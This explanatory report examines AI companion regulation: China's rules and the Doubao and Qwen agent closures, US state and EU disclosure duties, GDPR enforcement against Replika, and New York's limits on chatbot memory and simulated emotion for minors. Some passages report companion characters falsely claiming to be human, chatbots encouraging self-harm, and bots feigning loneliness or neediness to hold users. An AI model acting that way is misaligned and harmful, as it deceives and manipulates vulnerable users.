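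Article 16 also gives users the right to copy and delete their chat records and other past interaction data. It does not specify a format or how easy copying must be. It does not mention summaries a companion may have written about the user, or require operators to make a character work on another service.

Article 20 requires notice before a service ends, or a prompt announcement if advance notice is impossible. It sets no minimum notice period, and it does not apply when a service continues but the companion changes. An operator could make a companion cold overnight, as Luka did with Replika, without breaking this article. *告别“赛博恋人”* (程, 2026), a Beijing News report, includes a similar complaint from someone who claimed to be a minor. The complainant said that an app undergoing "compliance adjustment" had repeatedly forced changes to a character they had paid for and restricted its romantic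 side, without warning.

An operator that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to $15,000), unless another law sets a penalty. The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also suspend new registrations or order the service to close.

### What the companies closed

ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both let users build customised characters called "agents". A user could choose an agent's identity, tone and manner of speaking, and each agent kept a separate memory of its conversations, according to the technology site IT之家's report on Doubao's notice, *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). Sixth Tone reports that many people modelled their agents on celebrities, game characters, dead relatives or former partners. Doubao had more than 8 million agents by May 2024.

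The companies closed these sections but kept the main chatbots running:

| Chatbot | Announced | Closed | Old conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Not reported | 30 June | Not reported |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 July | 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 3 or 4 July | 15 July | Users had to export them before the closure |

Alibaba's dates were confusing, and a user planning a last conversation could not have been sure which day to choose. *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, describes a second Qwen notice that gave 10 July as the closing date for human-like and user-built agents. But on the afternoon of 15 July, the Beijing News reporter could still open the agent sections of both Doubao and Qwen and use recommended agents.

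Saving a long history from Doubao was laborious. The company suggested taking screenshots or sharing the conversation as text. One person with more than a year of conversations expected to scroll through tens of thousands of messages and select them one by one, according to 虎嗅网's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026), a republished Economic Observer report. Article 16 doesn't specify how much effort an operator can demand, so it is unclear whether this satisfied the right to copy. Qwen had an export function, which *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (王, 2026) traces to version 6.12.9 of the app, but anybody who missed the closing date lost access to both the character's settings and the conversations.

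### Trying to rebuild a companion

Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, or nearly 1,000 a day. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she told the Associated Press in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026). She never got to say goodbye. The article does not explain why, although Doubao's users had 12 days between the announcement and the closure. An in-app notice does not help users who see it too late or cannot bring themselves to say goodbye.

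ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters and stories. They could move some of their data there, but not the memory of past conversations, and Li Linlin felt the experience was not the same.

Others tried to restore their companions by uploading old conversations to other companies' apps. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that characters rebuilt on Maoxiang and other apps had different voices and reasoned and remembered differently. A copied transcript could restore only some of the facts a companion had remembered, and it could not restore the companion's manner.

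One Doubao user gave up on Maoxiang partly because of its advertisements and different interface. After 15 to 20 minutes, the app would display a message that the user's "energy" had run out. The user could then wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. These interruptions may have disappointed the user as much as the character did.

The previous November, a woman surnamed Chen had created an agent based on her ex-boyfriend, using his background, his manner of speaking and recordings of his voice. By the time Doubao closed the feature, she and the agent had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another version on a third platform, but neither felt the same. She told Sixth Tone that she would gladly pay to have the original back.

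ByteDance evidently knew how to build a migration tool. On 14 October, the day before Doubao's deadline for saving agent data, its product for work began importing conversations and memories from ChatGPT and other services. It also imported the original context, so users did not have to explain everything again, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作上线数据迁移功能* (2026). A similar tool for companions could have preserved the shared history, though not necessarily the voice or manner.

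The same problem may soon arise in the United States. Character.AI, which had about 12 million monthly users, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Users can export their records, but the company has not promised that their characters can continue elsewhere.

### Whether the law required closure for adults

The Measures did not require operators to withdraw companions from adults. Article 14 bans virtual partners only for minors, and Article 6 encourages operators to offer companionship to older people and support to groups with special needs. Article 22 requires a safety assessment once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, so large companion services are presumably legal.

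Other companion apps also stayed open. ByteDance kept Maoxiang running, which had about 257,000 daily users in May. MiniMax, whose app Xingye had about 301,000, told the Economic Observer that it had a compliance plan and did not expect major changes.

The rules seem to have caused the closures. Doubao's notice cited only a "product adjustment", but a ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct reason. The employee said the company could not adequately check so many user-made agents before and during use. Some users flirted with agents designed for language practice, so even an exempt tool could become a companion. This explains why ByteDance and Alibaba also removed task agents that the Measures do not cover.

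In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026) that the main reasons for the closures were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. Xue said people disagree about what counts as emotional interaction, so some companies chose to suspend a service rather than risk breaking the rules. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticise the definitions and find it unclear which businesses the duties apply to. They recommend defining the key terms with both a general description and a list of examples.

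The fines are too small to explain the decision. An order to stop registering users would matter far more to Doubao, which had hundreds of millions of them. Officials were also applying pressure before the Measures took effect. In June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents that broke existing rules and briefed nearly 100 platforms on the new rules.

The companies may have had commercial reasons too. Voice and images had made free companions more expensive to run, and Doubao had just introduced paid features aimed mainly at office work. Keeping millions of free characters would have meant paying for both the computing and the checks.

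Moving companions to a separate app was a reasonable way to comply. He Qianggao, a lawyer, told the Economic Observer that it was the cleanest solution because a general assistant and a companion need different controls. But that does not explain why the move had to be so abrupt. The companies had 96 days from the publication of the Measures until they took effect, and ByteDance gave Doubao's users 12 days' notice. It could have used some of the earlier time to warn people sooner or build an export tool.

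### The case for the rules and the case against withdrawal

According to Beijing News, the regulator sees promise in companions for child care and for older people, but says they can harm minors, threaten users' lives and health, and weaken information security. Some of the concern comes from specific cases. Xue's interviewers cite a 2025 report that a chat app had sexual conversations with a ten-year-old girl and encouraged her to cut her wrists, even after she gave her age. Experts quoted by the Associated Press also point to suicides among young Americans who had used companions.

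The concern about dependence extends to adults. In Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), the law professor Zhang Linghan warns that people who rely on companions may become worse at resolving conflicts and forming deep relationships.

Some users suspect that the government wants women to have more children instead of AI boyfriends. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that officials ban any app that keeps women from giving birth. The text of the rules gives this theory little support, because it still allows adults to have virtual partners.

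Critics argue that the closures hurt people who had few other sources of comfort. Song had used AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. A student called Ruirui, who had a leg condition and had faced verbal abuse at school, talked for more than 200 days to a character based on a singer. She instructed it never to look down on her. When she mentioned her legs, it described pushing her through a foreign city at sunset instead of repeatedly telling her to go to hospital. She was about to start her last year of secondary school, so she may have been a minor. If so, the law could have cut her off from a romantic companion even if the app had stayed open.

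Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that users want to keep a sense of being remembered and understood. She favours better regulation of platforms over outright bans, and says operators should give people ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. She adds that users can recover only if others acknowledge their distress. This is plausible, but the interviews cannot establish it.

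Companions remain available. After 15 July, other chatbot services reported an influx of Doubao and Qwen users and began to check their identities. This makes it less likely that the closures left most people with nobody to talk to, or that they cured anyone's dependence, since heavy users could continue elsewhere.

Another reply is that some users may be better off without their companion. Chen, the woman who had recreated her ex-boyfriend, described an addiction that made her cling to the past. She came to value the agent more than her memories of him. But she looked for a replacement as soon as the agent was gone, so the closure had not solved her problem by the time she spoke to Sixth Tone. A gradual reduction with support might have suited her better than a shutdown on a fixed date.

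Research on companions does not settle the argument. In experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that companions relieved loneliness over a week, but Kirk and colleagues found no effect on emotional or social health after a month. A 2026 study described by 爱范儿 surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Those who used it mainly for companionship, used it heavily and disclosed more to it tended to have lower well-being, especially if they had few people around them. They may have been unhappy before they started, in which case taking the companion away could make things worse.

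The evidence gathered since July is mostly journalism, and reporters looked for people with a story to tell. Beijing News counted 344 complaints about agents on one consumer site by 15 July, but these included a dispute over an "AI girlfriend" membership that was unrelated to the closures. The founder of a companion app that shut in 2025 told the Economic Observer that most users did not have a very deep bond with their characters, and that many opened several characters without typing a word. The grief in the interviews is real, but it may be uncommon among the people who lost an agent.

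The closures also offered an unusual chance to measure how losing a companion affects adults. Researchers could compare people who lost their Doubao agents with similar people whose Xingye companions remained available, and ask both groups about loneliness, sleep and time spent with friends. The groups would differ somewhat because users chose their apps, but the closing date did not depend on how any individual user felt. Researchers who start now would have to rely on people's memories of how they felt before the closures, or on usage records that the companies may have deleted.

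## Laws that require companions to disclose what they are

China's rules require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, in addition to the reminders after every two hours of use. Twelve US states and the European Union now have similar duties. These duties cover only the fact that the companion is a machine. What the companion has stored about its user falls mainly under data protection law, and an operator can disclose either one without the other.

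### New York's definition of a companion

New York passed its law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, with the state budget in May 2025. The notice rule took effect on 5 November, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

The definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user by:

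- keeping information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and encourage further use;
- asking emotion-based questions that the user did not prompt; and
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The word "and" suggests that a system must do all three. Anna's companion would qualify if it stored the record about Biscuit, opened Thursday's conversation by asking how she was coping, and kept talking with her about it. If it only answered her questions, it might fall outside the law no matter how much it remembered.

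A warm companion with no persistent memory would probably not be covered either. This is odd because, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm manner increased signs of dependence much more than memory did. Memory and unprompted questions are sensible ways to recognise a product built for a relationship, but they are poor indicators of how much it affects people.

The law excludes customer service systems, internal business tools, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. It is unclear whether it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, which some people use as companions.

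The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users clearly, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not give this opening notice more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Someone who chats for ten minutes at breakfast, twenty at lunch and two hours before bed need see only one notice that day, at breakfast. The three-hour rule affects only people who talk for at least three hours without a break, and Article 47 does not define how long a break has to be.

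New York's law, as enacted, does not require operators to state that a companion "is unable to feel human emotion", although *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), an interview published by Michigan State University, quotes it as doing so. An operator can therefore comply with a notice that Jessie is not human and still let her say that she is afraid of being left alone.

Article 47 also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal remarks and referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund, according to AGORA's full text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

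### Who has to be told, and how often

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the chatbot must give adaptive, human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition does not mention stored information, though sustaining a relationship for long would be difficult without it. Because the definition depends on capability rather than design, a general assistant could meet it more easily than New York's definition.

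California's notice rule, however, is weaker for adults. An operator has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Someone who downloads a companion app and picks its face and personality knows what she is talking to, so the operator may never have to tell her. The operator must tell users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is artificial, and every three hours it must suggest that they take a break.

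By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on AI companions. New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI and a procedure for responding to suicidal users. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties to protect minors, though New York dealt with minors in a separate law in 2026. Several states also forbid chatbots to present themselves as mental health professionals.

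State laws differ in which chatbots they cover. Most cover only those with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. In those five states, an operator could not avoid the law by switching off its product's memory.

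Washington has the strictest notice rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), operators must tell users that a companion is not human at the start of an interaction and every three hours, or every hour if the user is a minor. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. Several other states forbid such claims only when the user is a minor.

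| Law | Which adults get a notice | How often |
|---|---|---|
| New York | All users of an AI companion | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours of continuing use |
| California | Those whom the chatbot would otherwise mislead | No fixed interval |
| Washington (from 2027) | All users | At the start, then every three hours |
| EU AI Act | All users, unless the machine is obvious | By the first interaction; for companions, probably repeated |

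Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus had come into force and postponed other parts of the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It gave companies until 2 December to put machine-readable marks on content generated by systems already on the market, but it did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that national authorities do most of the enforcement and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

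The Act does not set an interval for reminders. In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) considers one prominent notice before the first interaction usually enough, but says periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people may become attached or dependent, giving AI companions as an example. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the chatbot an "assistant" counts as disclosure. The provider must also ensure that the system discloses what it is whenever somebody asks.

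Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. It applies the exception to a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, because no other person could be there, but not to a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. Providers also cannot argue that everybody has heard of chatbots, since people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one.

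### Whether reminders reduce attachment

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, explained the thinking behind the law in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025). He said that people know a companion is an AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human", and a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. His argument assumes that a brief reminder can change a feeling that has built up over months, even in someone who was never deceived.

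Few people seem to need to be told that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a policy with a chatbot. Of the 509 who saw no label, 98% correctly answered afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Almost a third of those who saw no label (29.5%) believed they had seen one. The experiment concerned persuasion, not attachment, and the chats were short, but people who have used a companion app for years seem unlikely to be less aware of what it is.

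Awareness does not prevent attachment either. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became attached to chatbots they knew were artificial. All of this is compatible with Bores's theory, which assumes that users know. An experiment would support his theory if users who got reminders became less attached than users who did not. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, told Higley that there is no clear evidence of such an effect.

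The closest evidence in favour is indirect. De Freitas summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But people who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported that it had affected their dealings with other people more. If a reminder made a companion seem less human, it might weaken that effect. However, the researchers did not test a reminder or assign people to see the chatbot as human-like, so some other difference between participants could explain the result. The word games were also more habit-forming than the companion, so an activity can be habit-forming without seeming human, and disclosure would not address that.

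Experience with other warnings suggests that these disclosures may not work well. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites evaluations in which standard disclaimers often had limited effect in real use. The European Commission also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see too often.

### Whether reminders can do harm

Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, go further, arguing in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders may make some users worse off. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

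People may tell a chatbot their secrets because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip at school or work. Confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder that the companion is a machine might therefore reassure users that it is safe to say more, and so strengthen the attachment that the law was meant to weaken.

This is possible, but other evidence suggests that a reminder would make people confide less. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that people worried less about privacy, and were more willing to disclose personal information, when a chatbot seemed more human-like. In a small experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 22 people revealed more to a chatbot introduced as human, apparently even when they knew it was not. None of the studies tested repeated reminders on people who already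 had a companion, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

The argument about distress is more convincing. Some users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it is not a person, which researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius fears that reminding isolated people that their companion is not human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". One user studied by Nguyen and colleagues wrote to a companion that venting to an AI was sad "because it feels like I have no one else". That user was already thinking about what the companion was while asking it for help, so a notice at that moment would have added no information and might well have hurt.

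The two researchers' greatest worry is that a user who is told the companion cannot be reached in this reality might become suicidal. They point to a young person whose last message before dying by suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot. A single case cannot show that a reminder would have made any difference, and Campos-Castillo acknowledges that outside stress and mental health problems may lie behind both heavy chatbot use and an interest in other realities. But the possible harm is serious enough to justify testing reminders on vulnerable users before requiring more reminders.

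These claims are in some tension. If users already know that a companion is a machine and this makes no difference to them, a reminder should neither deepen attachment nor cause distress. The researchers' argument works only if a reminder brings to mind something people had pushed aside, as Bores also assumes. Both sides therefore expect reminders to affect how people feel, but disagree about whether that would help.

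Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect the harm from reminders to depend on the conversation. They call for research into when operators should send a reminder and when they should hold it back, not for abolishing reminders. New York's law allows a little flexibility in timing. It requires a notice at least every three hours, so an operator could show one early, while a user is chatting about detective novels, to avoid interrupting her an hour later when she is talking about a death. Operators have less flexibility with the opening notice, and some people open the app when they are upset.

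Researchers could also use the new laws to gather the missing evidence. If operators began showing notices in New York in November 2025 but not in neighbouring states, researchers could compare how users in each place changed. An operator could learn more by randomly varying the timing and wording of notices among users who must receive them anyway.

### Companions that answered that they were human

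A notice does less good if the companion contradicts it. Andelka Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, a technology law scholar at the University of Leicester, published replies that companion characters gave in November 2026 when she asked whether they were human. Of seven characters on five services, five claimed to be human and two did not:

- On Character.AI, a time traveller answered that she was human, and a character based on Oscar Wilde said "I am quite human, I assure you".
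- On Nastia, one character called itself "fully flesh and blood", while another admitted that it was "not quite human".
- On Kindroid, a second time traveller claimed to have been born human.
- On Nomi, a character said it "definitely" thought it was human. Later it said that it could not tell whether it was an AI.
- Pi replied that it was an AI.

Phillips does not present these examples as a survey, so they cannot show how often companions make such claims. The services may also have displayed a notice elsewhere on the screen.

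Some of the answers are harmless. Nobody will believe they are talking to the real Oscar Wilde, and a user who has chosen to talk to a time traveller may want her to stay in character. But a lonely or confused person could believe the "flesh and blood" reply. Phillips had simply asked the character to tell her if it was human. It offered "to answer straight-up", gave a false answer, and then asked whether she had been talking to some sketchy characters.

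Each law would treat this reply differently. An operator might satisfy New York's rule by showing a notice at the start, even if the character contradicted it five minutes later. California would require a notice if a reasonable person would be misled, which seems likely here. Washington's law will require reasonable measures to prevent the character from making the claim, and the European Commission already expects a truthful answer from systems covered by the AI Act.

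An honest answer to a direct question also avoids much of what worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, because the user has chosen the moment and wants to know. The answer may still be painful, but a false one would leave the person to find out later, when they might be more attached. A duty to answer truthfully is meant to prevent deception, which the examples show does occur, so the evidence for it does not depend on whether scheduled reminders work.

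### What a companion must disclose about stored information

The common duties that Tobey and colleagues identify do not require operators to tell users what a companion remembers. New York's lawmakers treated retaining information as a characteristic of a companion, but the notice they wrote does not mention it. Yet *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that a chatbot cannot develop a continuing relationship without storing what users tell it, which may include their secrets, sexual orientation or thoughts of suicide.

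In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of this gap. Article 13 requires a business that collects personal data from someone to tell them what it will use the data for, the legal basis for each purpose, who will receive the data, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. The business must also tell them about their rights to see, correct and delete the data. Article 12 requires all of this information to be in clear and plain language. The European Commission confirms that the AI Act's notice has a different aim and does not replace these duties.

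Italy's data protection authority applied these rules to Luka, Replika's maker. On 10 April 2025 it confirmed the violations alleged in its February 2023 order and fined Luka €5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data by 2 February 2023, its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects, and the company had no way of checking users' ages, although it said it excluded minors. The authority found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient.

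Replika's privacy policy was vague, which was one of the main problems. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* explains that the policy mentioned contractual necessity, consent and legal authorisation without specifying which applied to which use of the data. This matters because a user's options depend on the basis. If the operator stores the fact that Biscuit is ill so that the companion can ask after him, it might argue that this is necessary to provide the service she signed up for. If it also trains a new model on the conversation, it needs a basis for that too. If that basis is consent, she can withdraw it and keep her companion, but she can't know this unless the policy states which basis applies.

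When the Italian authority announced the fine in May 2025, it opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika, including what kinds of data Luka used and whether it anonymized the data. A legal challenge to the fine was pending at the time.

The case had nothing to do with whether users knew that Replika was a machine. A perfect notice on that point would not have cured any of the violations. But a privacy policy that satisfied the authority would also have told users little about their own companion's memory, because a policy describes kinds of data and is the same for everybody. The table shows what Anna might want to know, with invented answers:

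| Question | Answer for Anna |
|---|---|
| What has the operator kept? | Biscuit was ill in March; Anna worries easily |
| Where did it come from? | She mentioned the illness; the model inferred the worrying |
| What is it for? | Choosing what the companion brings up, and training new models |
| How long will it last? | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days in logs |
| Who else can see it? | Staff who review conversations, and a company that hosts the data |

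The disclosure "You are talking to an AI" answers none of these questions. A privacy policy should answer the last three in general terms. For the first two, Anna can request a copy of her data under Article 15 of the GDPR, including what the operator has inferred about her. But she has to think to ask, and the operator normally has a month to reply. By then the companion may have updated or replaced many of the records.

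Users cannot work out the answers by talking to the companion. Some, like several of the mathematics tutor's pupils, feel remembered when the machine has recalled nothing about them. Failing to notice that a companion is drawing on memory is riskier, because Anna would not think to correct or delete an impression of her that the companion never mentioned.

A notice about memory would therefore give most users new information, unlike a notice that the companion is a machine. There is some evidence that this difference matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling one group that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, which was less obvious than the fact that it was an AI, reduced persuasion. But fewer people remembered this disclosure afterwards, about 79% compared with 98% for the AI label. People might remember a longer notice about memory even less well, and nobody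 has shown that it would change what they confide or how attached they become. It could also upset them, as some of Snackbot's remarks did.

The answers can also change after a user has read them. Character.AI entered bankruptcy with a vast collection of intimate conversations, some of them with very young users. Phillips warns that this data may be sold or licensed. If so, people who accepted the company's terms years ago could have their conversations passed to a company they never chose to confide in.

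## Laws that restrict memory and simulated emotion for minors

New York's second companion law, S9051B, restricts the emotions that chatbots can display to people under 18 and the personal information they can use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law forbids a companion from telling a child that it misses her, which a disclosure law would allow as long as the companion discloses that it is a machine. In September 2026, California enacted its own law on chatbots and children, SB 1119, and the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act.

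Many descriptions of New York's law rely on earlier versions. In January, the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* said the bill would limit chatbots' pronouns, limit the storage of data about users' well-being, and let affected users sue. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), contains none of these provisions.

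### What a chatbot may not say to a minor

The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. Five concern emotions and relationships, and the table gives invented examples of each:

| The chatbot may not | Reply that breaks the rule | Milder reply that may also break it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was so lonely while you were at school" | Speaking as Abraham Lincoln for a history project |
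| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or act as an authority figure | "I'm your best friend" | "As your maths tutor, I suggest starting again" |
| Present personal opinions or emotional appeals as its own | "Please don't go, I need you" | Naming a favourite dinosaur |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | "You're cleverer than all your teachers" | "Great job on that answer" |
| Ask about or comment on the user's emotions unprompted | "You seem sad. Is it about that boy?" | "This problem is frustrating, isn't it?" |

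The rule on opinions applies even if the child asks for an opinion. The rule on characters covers fictional characters, so it would end most role play for minors. A chatbot could still write a story about a lonely dragon, but it could not speak as the dragon.

The law would probably also prevent a companion from displaying a simulated mood to a minor. Auri, for example, writes as a tired character when its energy is low, which suggests that it is alive. The law less clearly covers a mood meter that rises when the user pays attention, because it refers to "outputs" and does not specify whether a number on the screen is one.

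Jessie's hint that she had one more thing to say doesn't clearly break any of the five rules. Another clause forbids outputs that put engagement above the chatbot's safety guardrails, but a hint doesn't necessarily override a guardrail. The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

The remaining clauses cover deception about the chatbot being a machine, sexually explicit material, promotion of self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, and encouragement to keep secrets or avoid seeking help.

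### The twelve-hour limit on memory

The memory clause covers information about a user's mental or physical health or well-being, and "matters personal to the user". A chatbot may not use such information if the user provided it more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session.

Suppose a 13-year-old tells a chatbot at 8 a.m. that she dreads her swimming lesson. At 4 p.m., in the same session, it can ask how the lesson went if she brings up swimming. At 9 p.m. it can't, because thirteen hours have passed. If she closed the app after breakfast and reopened it ten minutes later, the limit may already apply, because the law does not define a session (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

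The clause limits how operators use the information but does not stop them from storing it. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, but the operator can keep Mia's remark for years. The record could leak or pass to another company, and once Mia proved she was 18, her companion could presumably start using it.

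The scope of "matters personal" is also unclear. On a broad reading it includes a favourite animal, so a robot running on generative AI could not make the kind of remark that made children smile at Hero. Hero would be exempt because it followed a script. The information must also have come from the user, so the clause may not cover something a parent entered in the settings. An impression that the model formed from Mia's messages, such as "worries easily", probably counts, but this is not stated in the law.

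### Who gets the restricted version

The law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes general assistants, whereas Article 47, the 2025 disclosure law, covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship.

The age rule extends the limits to many adults. A "covered minor" is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but the operator may provide the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a covered minor. Anyone who hasn't been checked therefore gets the restricted version. If Anna lived in New York and declined the check, her companion could not use Monday's news about Biscuit on Thursday.

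Operators cannot verify age just by having users tick a box that says "I am over 18". Until state regulations set out other methods, operators must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either does not need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

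Systems that businesses use internally are exempt. Chatbots provided solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency, research or technical help, are also exempt, but only if they cannot answer questions on other topics. A general assistant that helps with homework fails this test because it will also discuss other subjects, such as a user's parents' divorce. A tutor restricted to algebra might pass if teaching counts as research or technical help.

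The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law does not define what counts as a single violation. If each reply counted separately, forty flattering messages could cost an operator up to $1 million.

### Three cases

A chatbot that tells a child it missed her breaks the rule on human emotions, and probably the rules on relationships and emotional appeals too, even if she asked, "Did you miss me?" It could instead answer that it is a program and doesn't miss people. "Nice to see you again" is harder to classify because it literally implies pleasure, but most people would hear it as good manners.

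According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, raised the case of a child who tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy, then returns the next day to ask about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the allergy to warn her, because it is health information from an earlier session and the clause has no exception for safety.

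The flaw raised in the objection is real, but the chatbot could still warn the child. Without using anything she told it, it could say that the bar contains peanuts and is dangerous for anyone allergic to them. It could also ask whether she has any allergies, because that is not a question about emotions. Both are weaker than "You told me you're allergic to peanuts", and a child who hears a general warning about every snack may stop listening.

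The attorney general is unlikely to sue over an allergy warning, but an operator may not want to rely on that. The simplest way to comply is to turn off all memory for minors, including memory that protects them.

Suppose a 14-year-old boy tells a chatbot on Monday evening that he has been hurting himself. During that conversation, the chatbot can use what he said and direct him to a crisis service. On Tuesday, in a new session, he mentions that he has given his guitar away. The remark could be innocent, but after Monday's conversation it is a warning sign. The law forbids the chatbot to connect the two remarks, and asking him whether he is all right might also break the rule on unprompted emotional questions.

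This is more serious than the allergy case because a general warning wouldn't work. A chatbot can mention peanuts whenever someone asks about a chocolate bar, but it can't sensibly offer a crisis line to every boy who gives away a guitar.

The law restricts features that use old information during an interaction with the user, so it does not appear to stop the operator's trained staff from reviewing Monday's conversation or contacting a parent that night. But the operator would need enough staff, and some children have good reasons not to want their parents told.

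### Why New York acted, and what critics say

Brinsa reports that the sponsors' memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, exploiting the users' attachment and making them feel guilty. Common Sense Media, which helped develop the bill, states in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that the bill targets companionship simulated through personification, emotional engagement and user data.

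At the signing, Hochul read a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Hochul said the boy had never told his parents of his intentions but had told the chatbot, which encouraged him. The ban on promoting self-harm directly addresses such encouragement. The case for the emotional rules is less direct, because it assumes that a teenager who sees a chatbot as a friend is more likely to confide in it instead of in people who could help.

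Experiments support the emotional rules better than the memory clause. Warmth mattered far more than memory in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and people took longer to leave when Jessie claimed to need them. But all of this evidence comes from adults, and a 12-year-old may react differently to a chatbot that says it is lonely. The trials also did not measure what might happen to a child's secrets once a company had them.

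The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a May memo from a New York business group, objected to two provisions that legislators have since removed. One was a ban on first-person pronouns, which the memo said would stop a shopping assistant from saying "I found three options for you." The other allowed private lawsuits with punitive damages. The council's complaint that the twelve-hour limit is arbitrary still applies, as does its concern about accessibility. A pupil with dyslexia who asked for short sentences last week might have to ask again today.

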